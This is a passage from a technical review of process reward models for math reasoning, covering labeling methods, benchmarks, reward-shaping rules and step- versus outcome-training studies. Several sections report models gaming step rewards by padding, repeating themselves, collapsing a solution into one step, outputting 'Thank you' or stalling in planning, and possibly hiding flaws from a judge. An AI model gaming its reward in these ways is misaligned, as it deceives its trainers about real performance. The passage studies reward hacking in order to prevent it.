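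Gadetsky and colleagues use neither human labels nor known answers. Their method, uPRM, puts a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then reads off how probable a language model finds those signs. Suppose it gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for a plus after each of three steps. The possible verdicts then score as follows:

| Verdict | Calculation | Score |
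|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

The method scores many solutions together, so that the marked solutions earlier in the prompt serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a PRM to choose verdicts with high joint scores. The joint score can be misleadingly high when every solution has the same verdict, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction. The PRM can learn only from the information about errors already in the original model, including incorrect information.

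### A number or a written critique

Most PRMs output only numbers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, replaced the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a score at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the usual output layer and trained the model to predict a label after each step. Either way, the PRM can score every step in a single pass over the solution.

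Researchers must combine the step scores to rank whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, the Math-Shepherd method takes the lowest, and Gadetsky and colleagues use the last. Multiplying penalizes long solutions. For example, ten steps that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.35, but their lowest and last scores are both 0.9.

Gan and colleagues' PRM explicitly connects its score for one step with its score for the next, which an ordinary PRM doesn't do. It makes this connection by estimating the probability that each step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs broken reasoning. Suppose the reasoning so far is valid with probability 0.95, and the next step has a 90% chance of breaking valid reasoning and a 10% chance of repairing broken reasoning. The probability that the reasoning is valid falls to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.10. If the following step has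 a 2% chance of breaking valid reasoning and an 80% chance of repairing broken reasoning, the probability rises to about 0.82.

For models that correct themselves, this is a better fit than a rule that treats everything after the first mistake as wrong. But PRM800K has few labels after the first mistake, so a model trained on it must learn about repairs mostly from whether whole solutions succeed. A correct answer reached by luck could then be mistaken for a repair. To reduce this risk, Gan and colleagues use solutions that a language model judge has filtered.

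Other judges, including the 2025 PRMs GenPRM and ThinkPRM, write a critique before they give a verdict. A general language model can do the same if prompted. A critique lets the judge redo a calculation or test a claim, and a person can read it to see why a step failed. But writing one takes much more computation. A numerical PRM can process a 500-token solution in one pass, while a judge that writes a 2,000-token critique needs about 2,000 passes, one after another. Writing a separate critique for each step, or combining several critiques by vote, would multiply the number of passes.

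Early results favoured written critiques. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that general models prompted to critique solutions were better at finding errors than the open PRMs then available. The best open-weight critic was about as good as GPT-4o, but worse than o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. However, a numerical PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K also beat the other open PRMs, so much of their weakness may have come from their labels rather than from the lack of a critique.

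### How often do judges find the first error?

Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench has become the standard test. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A judge must identify the first incorrect step in each solution or conclude that there is none.

The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the judge finds the exact first error in flawed solutions, and how often it accepts correct ones. If these are 30% and 90%, F1 is 2 × 30 × 90 ÷ (30 + 90) = 45. A judge that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0 because its accuracy on flawed solutions is 0%.

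Judging steps was hard even for the annotators, who all had doctoral-level training in mathematics and reference solutions to help them. ProcessBench kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions, so its scores describe performance on the clearer cases. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8%.

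The following F1 scores are for PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. The averages give equal weight to the four sets.

| Labels | Source | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Model judge | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
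| None (uPRM) | Gadetsky and colleagues, 2026 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| CPMI | Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 49.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 34.6 |
| Sampled continuations | Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| Symbolic errors | Chi and Wang, 2026 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

These PRMs have 4 to 14 billion parameters, so they are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Comparisons between studies are unreliable because the starting models differ. For example, uPRM has about twice as many parameters as the models Zhang and colleagues trained. Lee and colleagues also chose the score threshold that gave the best F1 on each dataset, which makes their results look somewhat better.

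Comparisons within a single study give clearer evidence. Zhang and colleagues labeled the same 860,000 solutions both by sampling and with the model judge, and the PRM trained on the judge's labels did better on every benchmark except GSM8K. A PRM trained on human labels did best overall with only 264,000 examples, all on MATH problems. But those examples contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole advantage.

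The PRM trained on sampled labels did badly on Omni-MATH partly because it rejected 46% of the sound solutions, as one would expect if sampling often labels sound steps on hard problems as wrong. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on the published Math-Shepherd labels, it accepted 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Sampled labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient, depending on how the labels are made.

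The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the PRMs to choose the best of eight solutions and checked only the final answer. PRMs trained on sampled labels averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. None did better than a simple majority vote, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a PRM gets credit on this test for choosing a flawed solution with a right answer. This may explain why the Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM papers reported that sampled labels beat PRM800K, because both compared the labels by how well the resulting PRMs picked out right answers.

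Gadetsky and colleagues argue instead that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely, because uPRM was about as good as supervised PRMs at choosing among eight solutions. But the ten PRMs in that comparison had average accuracies between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test barely distinguishes between them. Their stronger evidence is that, in reinforcement learning, models trained on uPRM's scores were less likely to learn to exploit them than models trained on a supervised PRM's scores.

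Newer tests target particular kinds of error. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, explains that *PRMBench* uses errors that a language model inserted and people then checked. It groups them under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. On PRMBench, Lee and colleagues' PRM scored 58.8 with CPMI labels and 38.8 with sampled ones, a much larger gap than on ProcessBench.

Chi and Wang tested larger models on 100 of their synthetic logic chains, each with 7 to 10 steps:

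| Model | Steps classified correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

Every model was less accurate at locating the first error than at classifying steps. Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error involves more than ordinary step classification. However, some of the gap is expected, because a judge must be right about all five steps to find an error at step 5. A judge that was right about each step 94.1% of the time, independently, would succeed only about 74% of the time. Gemini's 82.5% is therefore no worse than its step accuracy would suggest, and the result does not establish that locating errors requires a separate ability. These were also logic problems, so the percentages may not apply to mathematics.

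Sometimes a mistake begins before the first step that looks wrong. Suppose a shirt costs £40, which is 20% less than a coat, and a solution begins by calculating the coat's price as £40 × 1.2 = £48. This step looks plausible, and the error becomes obvious only when a later step takes 20% off £48 and gets £38.40 instead of £40. A judge that checks the steps in order may accept the first step and mark the later one wrong, although the later calculation is correct.

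Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, address this with a method that checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports what comes next. If the two checks disagree, the method breaks that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then compares the possible sources of the error, including steps before the one where the problem became visible. In the example, the £38.40 would count as evidence against the £48.

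## How do step scores become a training signal, and how do they fail?

When a long solution fails, training should ideally discourage only the steps that caused the failure. Finding those steps is the credit assignment problem. An outcome reward applies to the whole solution, so it penalizes the two good lines in Solution B along with the mistake in the first. A PRM that scored the three lines −1, 1 and 1 would allow training to discourage only the first line.

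Each step affects what the model writes next, so most training algorithms give it a return, which combines its own score with the scores of later steps. The rule for combining them determines which steps are penalized for a mistake and how a model could raise its reward without solving more problems, which is known as reward hacking.

### Adding up the scores

The standard rule is a sum:

return of step t = score of step t + γ × score of step t+1 + γ² × score of step t+2 + …

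The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later steps. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the remaining scores.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows what this rule does to a real solution from training. The problem was to rotate a complex number around a point. The model took three steps to think about its approach and six to do the calculation, which went wrong. The paper's PRM gave the incorrect steps negative scores.

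| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with a soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
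| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

If we ignore comparisons with other rollouts, training makes a step more likely when its return is positive and less likely when it is negative. Using the sum therefore makes all the thinking steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which have high scores. A model trained this way can get a higher return by thinking about the problem and never attempting it.

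A sum also rewards length. Suppose that a model pads a five-step solution with five harmless steps that each score 0.9:

| Rule | Five steps at 0.9 | Padded to ten | Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.2 | Padded to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Padding doubles the sum for the good solution and more than doubles it for the flawed one. Averaging removes the benefit when all the scores are equal, but padding still dilutes a bad step. Padding doesn't change the minimum, but it lowers the product, which creates an incentive to write fewer steps.

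### Taking the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum:

return of step t = the lowest score in the solution, if step t is the lowest-scoring step or comes before it; otherwise 0

To implement this, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual. With n steps, the weight of step i is

exp(−score of i ÷ T) ÷ [exp(−score of 1 ÷ T) + … + exp(−score of n ÷ T)]

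Low scores get large weights, and the weighted sum approaches the minimum score as T decreases. The last column of the rotation example uses T = 1, and step 5, the first incorrect step, gets the largest penalty.

The method was less precise in training than that column suggests, because Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1. At that setting, steps 1 to 5 of the same solution would each get about −0.66, steps 6 and 7 about −0.58, and the last two almost zero. The correct steps before the worst mistake would be penalized nearly as much as the mistake itself, so PURE doesn't single out the faulty step much better than an outcome reward does. Its main advantage is that a return cannot exceed the highest possible score for one step, however long the solution is.

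Training was much more stable with the minimum step score than with the sum. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates to the model's weights. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and accuracy reached 49.3%.

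### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should measure how much closer it brings the solution to the right answer:

reward for a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Suppose the chance starts at 40% and the next three steps raise it to 50%, 70% and 95%. The rewards are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, which add up to 0.55. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is the final chance minus the starting chance. If the model restates the problem after the first step, the chance stays at 50% and the extra step earns nothing.

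Rewarding the chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, would remove this protection. The three steps would earn 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.95 = 2.15, and the restatement would add another 0.50. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance of success, the model began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never got past this habit in training. In one answer, it restated a question about choosing 4 committee members from 25 and quoted the correct formula, but gave 104,005 instead of 12,650.

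It also matters whose chance of success the reward measures. Setlur and colleagues show that using the policy's own chance adds nothing to an outcome reward, because the standard training update already takes those changes into account. They therefore use a second model, called the prover, and combine the two:

effective reward = policy's chance of success after the step + α × change in the prover's chance

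The number α sets how much the prover matters. A prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails is no use, because its chance of success barely changes whether a step is good or bad. For example, a prover might sample K solutions and succeed if any of them is right. If a step raises the chance for a single solution from 10% to 30%, the prover's chance rises by 42 percentage points with K = 4, but by only 3 points with K = 32. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

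The cancellation prevents a model from increasing its reward by padding, but it doesn't make the steps valid. A progress reward would still encourage the false rule in Solution C. Padding could also increase the reward if it caused the model that estimates the chance of success to overestimate it.

### Deriving step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, needs no step labels. It trains a reward model only on whether final answers are right, and compares that model with a fixed reference model:

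reward for a step = β × log(probability of the step under the reward model ÷ its probability under the reference model)

The constant β scales the reward. If the reward model gives a step a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the reward is 0.41β. Training raises a solution's total reward if its answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong. PRIME keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, which gives the policy less chance to exploit an outdated reward model. These updates require known answers throughout training.

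Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) object in *Linking Process to Outcome* that this approach leaves unclear how a particular step is connected to the outcome. The labels constrain only the total, so a total of 1.2 could come from three steps at 0.4 or from one step at 1.2 and two at 0. The labels also treat Solution C as a success, so training raises its total even though it uses a false rule.

Their own method, CRM, uses conditional probabilities to tie each step to the outcome. It estimates h(t), the probability that step t puts the solution into a wrong state, given that all the earlier steps were right. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. Then:

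chance that the whole solution is right = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

reward for step t = log(1 − h(t))

Suppose the three steps of a solution have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60. The chance that the solution is right is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.37. The rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.92, which add up to the logarithm of 0.37, and the third step receives nearly all of the penalty. No step's reward can exceed 0, so padding can't raise the total, and it lowers the total if the PRM assigns any probability of error to the extra steps.

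The model behind CRM learns from the Math-Shepherd labels, which mark the step where a failed solution first went wrong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also trained a version without these locations and used each version to choose among solutions to MATH problems. As the number of solutions grew from eight to 128, accuracy without the locations fell from 47.0% to 38.2%, presumably because a larger set contains more bad solutions that happen to score well. With the locations, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. This is indirect evidence against relying on outcome labels alone.

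CRM makes two questionable assumptions. It treats every solution with a right answer as free of wrong steps, so false positives enter its training data as examples of good reasoning. It also can't represent a later step correcting an earlier mistake, because the estimated chance that a solution is right can never rise from one step to the next.

### Scoring a solution with the model's own probabilities

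Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, do without a separate reward model. Their method is for questions whose answers a program can't easily check, and it works as follows:

1. Show the policy the question and the correct answer, and have it write several explanations.
2. Keep the explanation that makes the correct answer most probable according to the policy. This becomes the reference.
3. Cut each ordinary attempt into pieces of equal length, up to a fixed number of pieces.
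4. After each piece, measure how much the attempt so far raises the probability of some remaining part of the reference, compared with a version in which the attempt is masked.
5. Average these scores, with more weight on later pieces. The score for the last piece is the log probability of the correct answer.

If the rest of the reference has a probability of 0.02 after the real attempt and 0.005 after the masked one, the score is log(0.02 ÷ 0.005) = 1.39. The method caps the number of pieces and averages their scores, so a model can't increase its reward just by adding steps.

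P2S uses these scores only when every properly formatted attempt in a group fails, which is when an outcome reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If any attempt succeeds, P2S uses the outcome reward instead.

Zhong and colleagues tested P2S on reading comprehension and medical questions, not mathematics. On the reading test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% without the step scores. Accuracy fell to 66.2% when they picked the reference explanation at random, so step scores based on a poorly chosen reference were worse than no step scores. Even the best reference only has to make the right answer probable, so its reasoning may be unsound, and a valid attempt that takes a different route may score badly.

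### What models have done to raise their scores

Besides the model that only thought about its problems, Cheng and colleagues saw two ways of gaming step scores by writing very few steps. One arose when they compared rollouts by subtracting the group's average step score from every step's score, which penalizes solutions with more steps. If the average is 0.2, a two-step solution with a total score of 0.8 ends up with 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, while a five-step solution with the same total ends up with 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to judge. Changing the comparison fixed this.

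The other failure was harder to fix. When the only reward came from the PRM, the model eventually began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only that step and the text before it. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, so it can score well even though no solution follows. With the minimum rule, this began at around update 270 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same kind of failure appeared in every run that used only PRM scores.

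In other studies, models have gained reward by writing too much. Ye and colleagues added the average PRM score to an outcome reward and found that solutions became steadily longer, with verbose and repetitive steps. One possible reason is that extra steps dilute the bad ones, as in the padding example. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained models on two other kinds of PRM score. Repetition, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose almost to 1, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. CRM avoided this in the same experiment.

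Checking the final answer helps but doesn't always prevent training from collapsing. Cheng and colleagues checked answers on a random tenth of the problems, and training became stable. But when they doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, long, highly repetitive solutions with correct answers began to appear at update 361. The answer checker accepted these solutions, the PRM didn't penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model then repeated itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

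### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made many researchers doubt that PRMs were worth using in training. For mathematics, the company used fixed rules instead of a reward model to reward correct answers, proper formatting and writing in the intended language. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to check for correctness, and because a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining.

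Defining a step is difficult but manageable in mathematics. Ye and colleagues start a new step at each new line, as do Setlur and colleagues, and P2S avoids the question by cutting text into equal pieces. The objection still has some force because the policy controls where the line breaks go, and the model that wrote one enormous step exploited this.

Judging steps remains difficult, as the ProcessBench results show, but training can work with a mediocre judge if the method doesn't rely on it too heavily. Ye and colleagues' filtering method, described below, averaged 51.7% on five benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 51.0% with a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter one. Adding the PRM's scores to the reward instead gave about 47% with either PRM.

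Later work mostly supports the objection about reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extends it to all neural reward models, including those that judge only outcomes. DeepSeek used such models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues likewise concluded that hacking is inevitable when a standard PRM supplies the only reward, although using the minimum step score delayed it.

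CRM is the best counterexample, since it resisted reward hacking even though its policy training used no known answers. It also solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43.3%), compared with 8 (26.6%) for PURE under the same conditions. But 30 problems is a small sample, and when Zhang, Shan and colleagues added an outcome reward to CRM, it solved only 10, which suggests that a good part of the difference is noise.

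Another reason for caution is that a reward that works in a short training run might fail in a much longer one. Cheng and colleagues planned only 500 updates for their mathematical models, with 512 solutions per update. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its R1 model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, with the same number of solutions per update but for 10,400 updates, about 20 times as many.

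The reward model also still needs retraining, which PRIME handles by updating it continually. Another option is to leave the PRM unchanged and reduce how much reward the policy can get by exploiting its errors.

### Filtering rollouts and penalizing flawed answers

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses a PRM to decide which rollouts to train on, while the reward still depends only on the final answer. It samples more rollouts than it needs and gives each one a consistency score:

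consistency = (average step score − length penalty) × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The length penalty applies to rollouts with only one step or too many. PROF then separates the right answers from the wrong ones and keeps a balanced number of each. It keeps the right answers with the highest step scores. For wrong answers, one version keeps those with the lowest step scores and another chooses at random. If six of eight rollouts are right and training needs four, PROF keeps the two highest-scoring right answers and both wrong ones.

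Separating the two groups matters because a wrong solution often contains several correct steps. When Ye and colleagues ranked all the rollouts together, the filter removed too many wrong answers, and this version did worst of those they compared.

The figures below are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Outcome reward only | Step scores added to reward | PROF, filtering right answers | PROF, filtering both groups |
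|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding step scores to the reward hurt all three models, most of all Llama. The PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models, so it may have scored Llama's inaccurately. Filtering only the right answers helped every time, though the gain for the 7B model was less than a point. PROF has to generate and score extra rollouts, but Ye and colleagues found that it still did better than plain GRPO with the same amount of compute.

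PROF improved the reasoning only modestly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of the right answers from the model trained with PROF, compared with 8% from the model trained with outcome rewards alone. In a separate check before training, PROF's filter discarded the lower-scoring half of the right answers, which included 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of them.

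Ding and colleagues do change the reward, but only downwards. Their method, FAPO, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts 1 from a right answer if a judge finds a flaw in the reasoning. A flawed right answer therefore earns 0. Since GRPO compares each rollout with its group, the effect of that 0 changes as the model improves:

| Group of eight rollouts | Advantage if sound | Advantage if right but flawed | Advantage if wrong |
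|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 1 right but flawed, 7 wrong | none in group | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Later: 4 sound, 2 right but flawed, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Training therefore encourages right answers reached through flawed reasoning until sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, and then discourages those flawed answers. The switch happens separately for each problem and needs no schedule.

FAPO depends on a fast, accurate judge. Ding and colleagues found that many small models flagged trivial issues, such as unsimplified fractions. They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on error locations marked by the larger Qwen3-32B. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on a solution and −1 for an incorrect one. If it correctly called a solution flawed but pointed to the wrong step, it lost reward in proportion to the distance from the marked error. This penalty discourages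 the judge from guessing "flawed" without finding the flaw.

With FAPO, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell during training, unlike in an earlier run with ordinary outcome rewards. Accuracy was also higher than with outcome rewards at nearly every checkpoint on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and solutions did not become longer. The judge can't raise any reward, so padding a wrong answer doesn't help the policy. Hiding a flaw from the judge could still avoid a penalty, so some of the fall in detected flaws might reflect better concealment instead of better reasoning.

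## Do models trained on step rewards reason better than models trained on answers?

A fair test would train the same model on the same problems, change only the reward, and check the steps as well as the answers. Few studies do all of this. In those that come closest, models mostly wrote sounder solutions after feedback on their steps. However, one small study found the opposite, and in the study with the largest gains, a much stronger model designed the reward.

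### Similar answers, fewer bad steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of step-level and answer-level training, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the word problems in GSM8K. One version of the model learned from answers alone. Starting from a prompt with five worked examples, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated this for several rounds. Another version learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which guided it on every step.

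With a majority vote over 96 samples, the model trained on answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and the model trained on written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But 19.8% of the answer-trained model's correct answers contained a bad step, compared with 11.4% of the other model's. For example, one problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-trained model correctly reached 12, but its solution included the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". Nothing in its training had discouraged sentences like that. But learning from answers needed only 1 to 4 tokens of human input per problem, while the written solutions needed hundreds.

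Uesato and colleagues also trained models with two kinds of scorer, because imitating good solutions differs from earning rewards for good steps. The step-trained scorer learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions. The outcome-trained scorer learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. In the results below, a scorer also chose the final solution from 96 samples. Trace error is the share of solutions with right answers that contain a bad step, and verified accuracy is calculated from the two columns before it.

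| What the model learned from first | Reward afterwards | Wrong answers | Trace error | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Right answer | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73.1% |
| Five worked examples | Outcome-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Right answer | 14.2% | 3.7% | 82.6% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% | 84.3% |
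| Human-written solutions | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% | 83.8% |

The paper's best-known result, a drop in trace error from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%, came from the outcome-trained scorer. The step-trained scorer gave 3.8%, and rewarding right answers directly gave 3.7%. Once the model had learned from human-written solutions, the choice of reward made no measurable difference to how sound its steps were.

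The outcome-trained scorer did well because it had largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may depend on the subject, because in simple mathematics a bad step rarely leads to a right answer. This is much less true of olympiad problems, where right answers often rest on flawed reasoning.

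The trace error rates are also imprecise, because the people who checked 200 correct answers from each model often disagreed. The 12.4% in the first row would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The step-trained scorer started from the weights of the outcome-trained one, so comparing the last two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of label.

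### A better scorer is not a better reasoner

Lightman and colleagues had many more step labels in their PRM800K dataset. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and compared different ways of picking one solution per problem. The step-trained scorer picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome-trained scorer for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. The step-trained scorer's lead grew as the number of samples increased.

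Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on either scorer's rewards. They used the scorers to choose among finished solutions, so the study doesn't show that training on step rewards improves reasoning, though it is often cited as evidence that step rewards do. They graded the choices only by final answer, so the result also doesn't establish that the chosen solutions had sounder steps.

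The two scorers also learned from different solutions. The outcome-trained scorer had about ten times as many, sampled at random, while the step-trained scorer learned from PRM800K, which contains mostly convincing wrong solutions. To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using their large step-trained scorer instead of human labellers. Some of the smaller scorers learned from a label for every step, and others from one label per solution, which came from either the large scorer or a check of the final answer.

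Step labels worked best, followed by the large scorer's whole-solution labels and then the answer check. Unlike the answer check, the large scorer can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, so part of the step labels' advantage over the answer check comes from removing these false positives. The rest comes from locating the mistake. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label that only marks the solution as wrong adds little information.

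The step-trained scorer also did better on 234 questions from science exams and mathematics contests that appeared after the model's pretraining data was collected. Choosing from 100 samples, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the 45 calculus questions, the outcome-trained scorer did worse than the majority vote, with 68.9% against 80.0%.

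Lightman and colleagues think they found a larger difference than Uesato and colleagues because they had more step labels. In their experiments, too, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar results.

Combining the two kinds of label can also improve accuracy. When Gan and colleagues used scorers to choose among sampled solutions, a standard PRM averaged 69.1% accuracy with step labels alone and 73.6% with both kinds, compared with 64.4% for a single attempt. Adding outcome labels to CRM, the method based on conditional error probabilities, raised its average from 72.1% to 73.4%.

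### Marking solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues did train the model that writes the solutions. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on the same 9,000 or so problems, with the same settings. One copy earned an outcome reward. The other earned a reward for its reasoning, which Mang and colleagues built in four stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. A rubric might give marks for checking that a denominator is not zero, or for justifying a general rule instead of testing a few cases.
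2. Gemini scores a varied set of solutions against the rubrics.
3. A third copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learns to reproduce Gemini's scores.
4. That copy scores each new solution during training, and its score divided by ten is the reward.

The reward is one number for the whole solution. It depends on the quality of the steps but doesn't identify which step was at fault.

The difference on AIME 2024 was large. These figures are the share of problems with at least one success in 1,024 attempts:

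| | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer with reasoning that Gemini accepted | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The contest has only 30 problems, so the second row represents a rise from 8 problems to about 19. The rubric-trained model also scored higher on all four benchmarks and at every number of attempts, whether or not Gemini checked the reasoning.

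The mix of flaws changed too. In Gemini's count, miracle steps, where the right expression appears after invalid working, fell from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which give more opportunities for small mistakes.

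One of their examples shows why the two kinds of flaw should not count equally. A point goes through a process that reflects it in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds it is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The answer-trained model mistook each of the three moves for a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its argument was invalid, but it still got the right answer because any two rounds return a point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model proved that two rounds cancel out and concluded that six must as well. It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking its work, but its argument is still valid because it doesn't depend on that check.

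The larger problem with the experiment is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores and judged the results. The rubric-trained model might have learned to satisfy Gemini in particular. To test this, Mang and colleagues had people check four solutions per problem from each model:

| | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Accepted as sound by the annotators | 251 | 304 |
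| Rejected as flawed by the annotators | 152 | 153 |
| Agreement between Gemini and the annotators | 87.9% | 88.4% |

Gemini does not seem to have favoured the rubric-trained model. Of the solutions that the annotators rejected, it accepted 8 from the answer-trained model and 1 from the rubric-trained one.

But the improvement in reasoning looks much smaller in the human figures than in the AIME result. The rubric-trained model produced 53 more sound solutions than the other model and about as many flawed ones. Its reasoning was flawed in 33% of its right answers, compared with 38% for the other model, and that difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Rubric training clearly helped the model solve more problems soundly, but it is less clear that it made a right answer more trustworthy.

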